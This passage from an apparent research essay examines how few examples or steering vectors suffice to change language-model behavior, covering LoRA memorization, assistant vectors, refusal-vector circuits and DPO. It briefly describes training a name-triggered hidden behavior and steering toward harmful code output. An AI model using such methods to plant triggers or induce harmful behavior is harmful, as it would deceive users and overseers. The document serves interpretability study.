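| 270 such numbers | About 7,200 | 270 |
| Which of the 28 rules that fit the three emails is the right one | 4.8 | No number of similar emails is enough |

The second row takes so many examples because each email is weak evidence. With 270 emails, a learner who goes by the majority will be correct about 95 percent of the time. In the last row, more emails like the first three provide no evidence, but one sentence from the person could supply the missing 4.8 bits.

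A single example can also contain more information than a model absorbs from it. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, planted random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits, in the training data of a small Qwen model. After three passes over the data, the adapter had stored an average of 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. The adapter had enough capacity to store more, since it had 2.2 million trained parameters and LoRA adapters in their other experiments could store at least 2 bits per parameter when trained for long enough.

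Reinforcement learning stored none of the planted eight-digit numbers. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that supervised training gets a signal from every token, while reinforcement learning typically gets one reward at the end of a long attempt. If the model never guesses a planted number, it gets no reward for that number.

When a model already has most of a skill, the weaker signal from reinforcement learning can be enough. Tan and colleagues also trained the model on 2,000 three-digit additions, and both methods reached about 94 percent accuracy. Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to those examples, and reinforcement learning about 57, so most of what the supervised model stored about individual examples was evidently unnecessary for that accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning may have done worse with only 13 trainable parameters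 because the model had to use some of its limited capacity for irrelevant details of the demonstrations.

If a few short examples are enough to adapt a model to a task, a short program can do the same, because it can contain the examples. If three emails in a prompt are enough, for instance, the length of their compressed text plus a script is an upper bound on the complexity of the task. But the existence of a short program doesn't guarantee that a few examples are enough to find it, and a short calculation shows how many it might take.

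Suppose someone tests every possible program of L bits on n random questions and keeps one that answers all of them correctly. A program that is wrong on a share ε of all questions passes with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are 2^L programs, so the chance that any program that bad gets through is at most 2^L × e^(−εn). Keeping this below 5 percent takes

n ≥ (0.69 × L + 3) / ε

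For a 208-bit program and an error rate of 10 percent, that is about 1,500 examples, and every additional bit adds about seven.

This guarantee applies to a learner with no preference among the programs. Language models have strong preferences, so the number of examples a behavioral change takes depends less on the length of the rule than on how strongly the model already favors it.

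## What small example counts show about how behaviors are represented

When a model picks up a behavior from a few examples, researchers often conclude that it had the behavior all along. The argument usually goes like this:

1. A few examples are enough to produce the behavior.
2. A few examples contain too little information to build a complex behavior from scratch.
3. So the model already represented the behavior, and the examples only selected it.

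This is probably right about polite emails, because models have read millions of them. It is less reliable as a general rule, since both premises can be true without showing what the model had before it saw the examples.

### How far the argument goes

The best evidence for the argument comes from changing what a model already knows before training. Donoway and colleagues measure learned information by adding up the bits needed to encode each training answer just before the model trains on it, then subtracting the bits the finished model would need for the same number of new answers. Random labels give a result near zero because nothing the model learns from them helps it predict new ones. In one experiment, they first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and the model then needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn the target task.

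They also describe how the information gained per example changes as the training set grows, which is more informative than a single count. The gain falls steadily if the model already has the ability, but rises for a while if it doesn't, because the model needs several pieces before any of them is much use. The two cases can be hard to tell apart because learning the answer format produces a quick early gain in both.

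But a few hundred examples can also train a model to combine abilities it already has into a new behavior. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Only 226 of the 2,509 training examples had French answers. After 8 to 12 passes, the model answered in French on 95 percent of prompts with female names, including names it hadn't trained on, and never on prompts with male names. Qwen could surely already write French and recognize female names, but its earlier training data probably contained little text that connects the two in this way.

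A model may also learn a behavior quickly without already having it, as a Spanish speaker learns Italian quickly. The multiplication experiment fits this explanation as well as it fits selection. Bigelow and colleagues' equation also leaves both possibilities open, because it predicts that a behavior needs few examples if the model already tends toward it, however the network represents that tendency. The fact that a behavior has a short program doesn't show how the model stores it either.

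### Three rival explanations

The training method may have too little capacity to learn a narrow change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent. A hundred 16-bit numbers hold only 1,600 bits, so a complex ability has to come mostly from the existing weights. But so few parameters might also be unable to store exceptions, and training them would then produce a broad change even if the model had no general representation of the behavior. Limited capacity is therefore a rival explanation for how far a change spreads, more than for where an ability came from.

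An easy test can also make a few examples look sufficient. COLD-Steer, for example, did much better on multiple-choice questions than in free text. In other cases, the example count may leave out data that the method generates, as with C3PO, which turns one sentence of feedback into thousands of machine-written prompts.

| Rival explanation | Experiment | Result that favors the rival | Result that favors an existing representation |
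|---|---|---|---|
| The method can't learn anything narrow | Fit the same parameters to an arbitrary rule | It fails even with plenty of data | It learns the rule but needs far more examples |
| The test is easy | Test free text, altered inputs and hard negatives | Most of the gain disappears | Most of the gain remains |
| The data was hidden elsewhere | Fix the settings in advance and remove the extra data | A few examples no longer work | A few examples still work |

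None of these experiments would show whether the model selects a behavior it already has or quickly learns a new one. To find out, researchers would need to identify the mechanism behind the behavior before giving the model any examples.

### Assistant vectors for a base model

*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the inference from an experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model stayed frozen while gradient descent jointly trained one vector for each of its 36 layers, or three per layer in the better versions. The vectors were trained to make conversations from a public fine-tuning dataset more probable, including the user's side. The runs used 100 to 20,000 conversations and trained 92,000 to 276,000 numbers, so this was closer to a small fine-tune than to CAA's single averaged vector.

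Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the results on 25 simple tasks, such as naming the capital of France and then answering follow-up questions. The best versions came close to the official chat model. Their main weakness was that they sometimes failed to end their turn and went on to write the user's next message. One version, trained on 1,250 conversations, typically managed six to eight exchanges before this happened. Another, trained with fifteen passes over just 100 conversations, apparently scored even better, though the author preferred using the 1,250-conversation version.

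Lack of capacity doesn't explain this result. The author cut each conversation off at 256 tokens, so 100 of them contain at most 25,600 tokens, about a tenth of the number of trained parameters. The easy test is a more serious problem, because it could miss large differences from the chat model on harder requests.

It is still plausible that the base model already had what it needed to act as an assistant, especially since three examples in a prompt made Llama 2 do so. But a recent base model was probably trained on many chatbot transcripts, which may be why it represents the assistant. Repeating the experiment on a base model trained only on text from before chatbots would show whether interviews, help forums and fiction are enough to produce that representation.

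### A vector for an arbitrary function

Dubiński and colleagues also tried to steer a model toward something it could not have seen in pretraining. They created a small neural network with 420 random parameters that turns four whole numbers between −50 and 50 into four others, and asked Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to predict its outputs. Before training, only 3 of the model's 3,000 answers had the right format. Putting examples in the prompt hardly helped. With 128 examples, the average error was 5.59, slightly worse than the 5.46 from always guessing the average output.

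They then fitted a steering vector of 2,048 numbers to 48,000 examples in 16 passes. They added the vector in one layer, at the last token of the prompt. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions explain. Always guessing the average scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0.

| Predictor | New whole numbers | The same numbers plus 0.5 | The same numbers written as words |
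|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear formula | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Steering vector | 0.39 | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| Student model | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned teacher | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The teacher was a LoRA trained on 50,000 examples. The student learned the function by training to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on 260,000 pieces of text unrelated to the task.

This is further evidence that a steering vector is large enough to learn something narrow. A fixed vector can't contain the function by itself, so it probably works by changing how the later layers combine their existing responses to the digits. That would explain why it fails when the same numbers are written as words. Some of the decline isn't due to steering, since the teacher got worse too. But on the numbers with 0.5 added, the teacher and the student each kept about three-quarters of their R², while the vector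 kept just over a quarter.

A behavior that a model knows from pretraining can take only one example to bring out. Dunefsky fitted each vector to one piece of harmful code, and the harmful behavior carried over to unrelated questions. That is much better evidence of an existing representation than a behavior that takes 48,000 examples and fails when the numbers are spelled out. However, the two experiments used different models and measures, and Dunefsky only had to make harmful answers more common, which is easier than getting four numbers right.

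A result on letter counting also shows that poor generalization doesn't prove an ability was missing. Without steering, the model counted the letters in a list of words correctly 27.3 percent of the time, so it already had some of the ability. A steering vector fitted to 39,600 examples raised this to 48.8 percent. The training answers only went up to 10, and the steered model was never correct when the answer was between 11 and 15. The unsteered model almost never was either, so the vector may have improved the ability only where it already existed.

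### What the linear representation hypothesis predicts

Researchers who steer models often assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents features of its input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, which applies this to every feature, from a weak version, which applies it to some. A causal version adds that a linear classifier can read the feature from the activations and that adding a vector to them can change the feature.

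If the hypothesis holds for a behavior, very few examples may be enough to find the direction. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes the ideal case, in which the two sides of every contrast pair differ by the same vector, so one pair would be enough. With noise, the number of pairs needed grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio, as in the estimate for CAA. That number doesn't depend on how complex the behavior is, so talking like a pirate could take no more pairs than using double spacing. Vectors computed from different samples should also converge on the same direction.

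A behavior that can be specified with few examples doesn't necessarily have a single direction. Examples in a prompt can work without one, and a behavior that does have one can still need hundreds of pairs if the differences are noisy. Bhattarai and Alhanai point out that the hypothesis also doesn't guarantee a separate direction for each concept, so a vector from a small sample may include other features that happened to occur with the behavior.

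Language models don't represent every relation as a constant vector. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for example, represent the days of the week in a circle. Suppose someone tries to compute a vector for "the next day" by averaging the steps from Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and so on. The seven steps lead back to the starting point, so their average is zero, and collecting more pairs doesn't help. The models represent the order of the days, but no constant vector can move every day forward by one.

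The weak version is almost impossible to refute, since a counterexample for one feature doesn't show how the others are represented. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity only makes sense for a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. The result can depend on which feature is tested. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99 percent accuracy. Similarly, a behavior may seem impossible to steer because the model represents it using different categories from the researcher's.

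Pretraining may affect which features become linear. The survey cites a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations whose terms often appear together, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. If behaviors work the same way, common behaviors should take fewer examples to steer than rare ones of similar complexity. Researchers could check this by counting examples of each behavior in an open pretraining dataset.

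### Different vectors for the same behavior

Vectors that produce the same behavior can be far from parallel, which makes it doubtful that each behavior has a single direction. The cosines between Dunefsky's four vectors were only about 0.2 to 0.4. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) computed refusal vectors by averaging differences, by making target responses more likely and by training on preferences. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.10 to 0.42.

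They then traced how each vector affected the rest of the network in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Around a tenth of the connections between components carried 85 percent of the effect, and the sets of connections for different vectors overlapped by about 90 percent. Each vector still worked mostly as before when limited to the connections found for another vector. A random set of connections twice as large carried less than a tenth of the effect.

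The part that already exists may therefore be the mechanisms in the model's later layers, which many different vectors can activate. This supports the idea that the examples select something already in the model, but not that the vector is the model's representation of it. Some of the overlap could also arise because certain connections carry any strong change made at that layer. Tracing a vector for another behavior, such as flattery, would show how much of the overlap is specific to refusal.

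Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behavior can never identify a unique steering vector. Adding a small steering vector **v** to the activations changes the output by approximately J**v**, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activations. If J**u** = 0 for some nonzero vector **u**, then **v** and **v** + **u** have approximately the same effect. But J changes with the prompt, and the proof shows only that such a **u** exists for a given J. For the two vectors to be interchangeable, the same **u** must have no effect on any prompt.

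Their experiments are also not conclusive. Adding random vectors of length 1 to a steering vector made little difference, but that is to be expected if the steering vector was much longer. In another test, they compared the average difference over 50 contrast pairs with the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines between these vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the steered texts got similar scores for traits such as formality and politeness. The scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the text much. That seems possible for the two vectors with a cosine of −0.54, since vectors that point in largely opposite directions should normally push a trait in opposite directions.

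Steering has little effect on some behaviors, as Braun found with some of his datasets. The model may still be capable of them, since Llama 3.1 8B imitated public figures much better when Bas and Novak prompted it than when they steered it.

### Does DPO add a single vector?

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO also works by adding roughly one vector to a model's activations, so that it changes how the model behaves without changing its values. Their derivation starts at the last layer, where the model scores each possible next token by multiplying the activation vector **h** by a vector **e** for that token. When two tokens follow the same prompt, the terms that turn scores into probabilities cancel, which leaves

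log p(preferred token) − log p(rejected token) = **h** · (**e**_preferred − **e**_rejected)

Moving **h** along the difference between the two token vectors widens this gap fastest. Raina and colleagues treat this difference as a universal direction that DPO applies to every prompt.

That step doesn't follow from the equation, because the direction depends on the pair of tokens, as Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) note in *MetaSteer*. Responses that begin "Sorry" and "Sure" give one direction, and responses that begin "Paris" and "Lyon" give another. The equation also applies only where the two responses first differ, because after that the model is working from different text and has a different **h** for each. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether there is a common direction.

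Raina and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on two public datasets and compared its last-layer activations with the original model's. The activations for different prompts changed in similar directions, mostly with cosines of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average change. At a cosine of 0.94, the part of a change that is specific to one prompt is still about 36 percent as long as the part shared by all of them, so some effects may depend on the prompt.

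Adding a vector to the original model's activations raised its alignment scores and reduced toxicity up to a moderate strength, but at higher strengths the text began to drift from the request. Subtracting the average change from the DPO model's activations brought its behavior almost back to the original. The subtraction adds little evidence, because if DPO shifts every last-layer activation by nearly the same amount, removing that amount must nearly restore the original activations, which determine the next token. The two experiments may also have used different vectors, since the paper describes the added one as a difference between token vectors and the subtracted one as an average over the dataset.

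A simple shift at the last layer can result from complicated changes in earlier layers. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that changes to the neurons most associated with toxicity reproduced only part of DPO's effect, while changes to four groups of neurons together could match or exceed it. Yet those changes were still organized around a direction for toxicity. Editing activations according to how each neuron's weights aligned with that direction reduced toxicity more than DPO did, without any preference pairs.

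These results don't show that DPO leaves a model's values unchanged, because Raina and colleagues measured toxicity, helpfulness, truthfulness and the geometry of the activations, but did not measure values separately. The evidence that DPO preserves abilities is better. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which DPO bypassed an ability learned in pretraining without removing it. But a model could retain an ability whether or not its values about using it had changed.

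A change that is easy to reverse isn't necessarily superficial. If a model represents a value as a direction, moving its activations along that direction could amount to changing the value. To find out whether the model's values changed, researchers would have to test it on decisions that the preference pairs didn't cover. For instance, they could train a model to refuse harmful requests in chat, then give it a task as an agent where the quickest solution would harm someone and nobody mentions the harm. If the model avoided the harm more often than before training, and subtracting the vector removed that caution too, the single vector would have changed more than the wording of the model's refusals.
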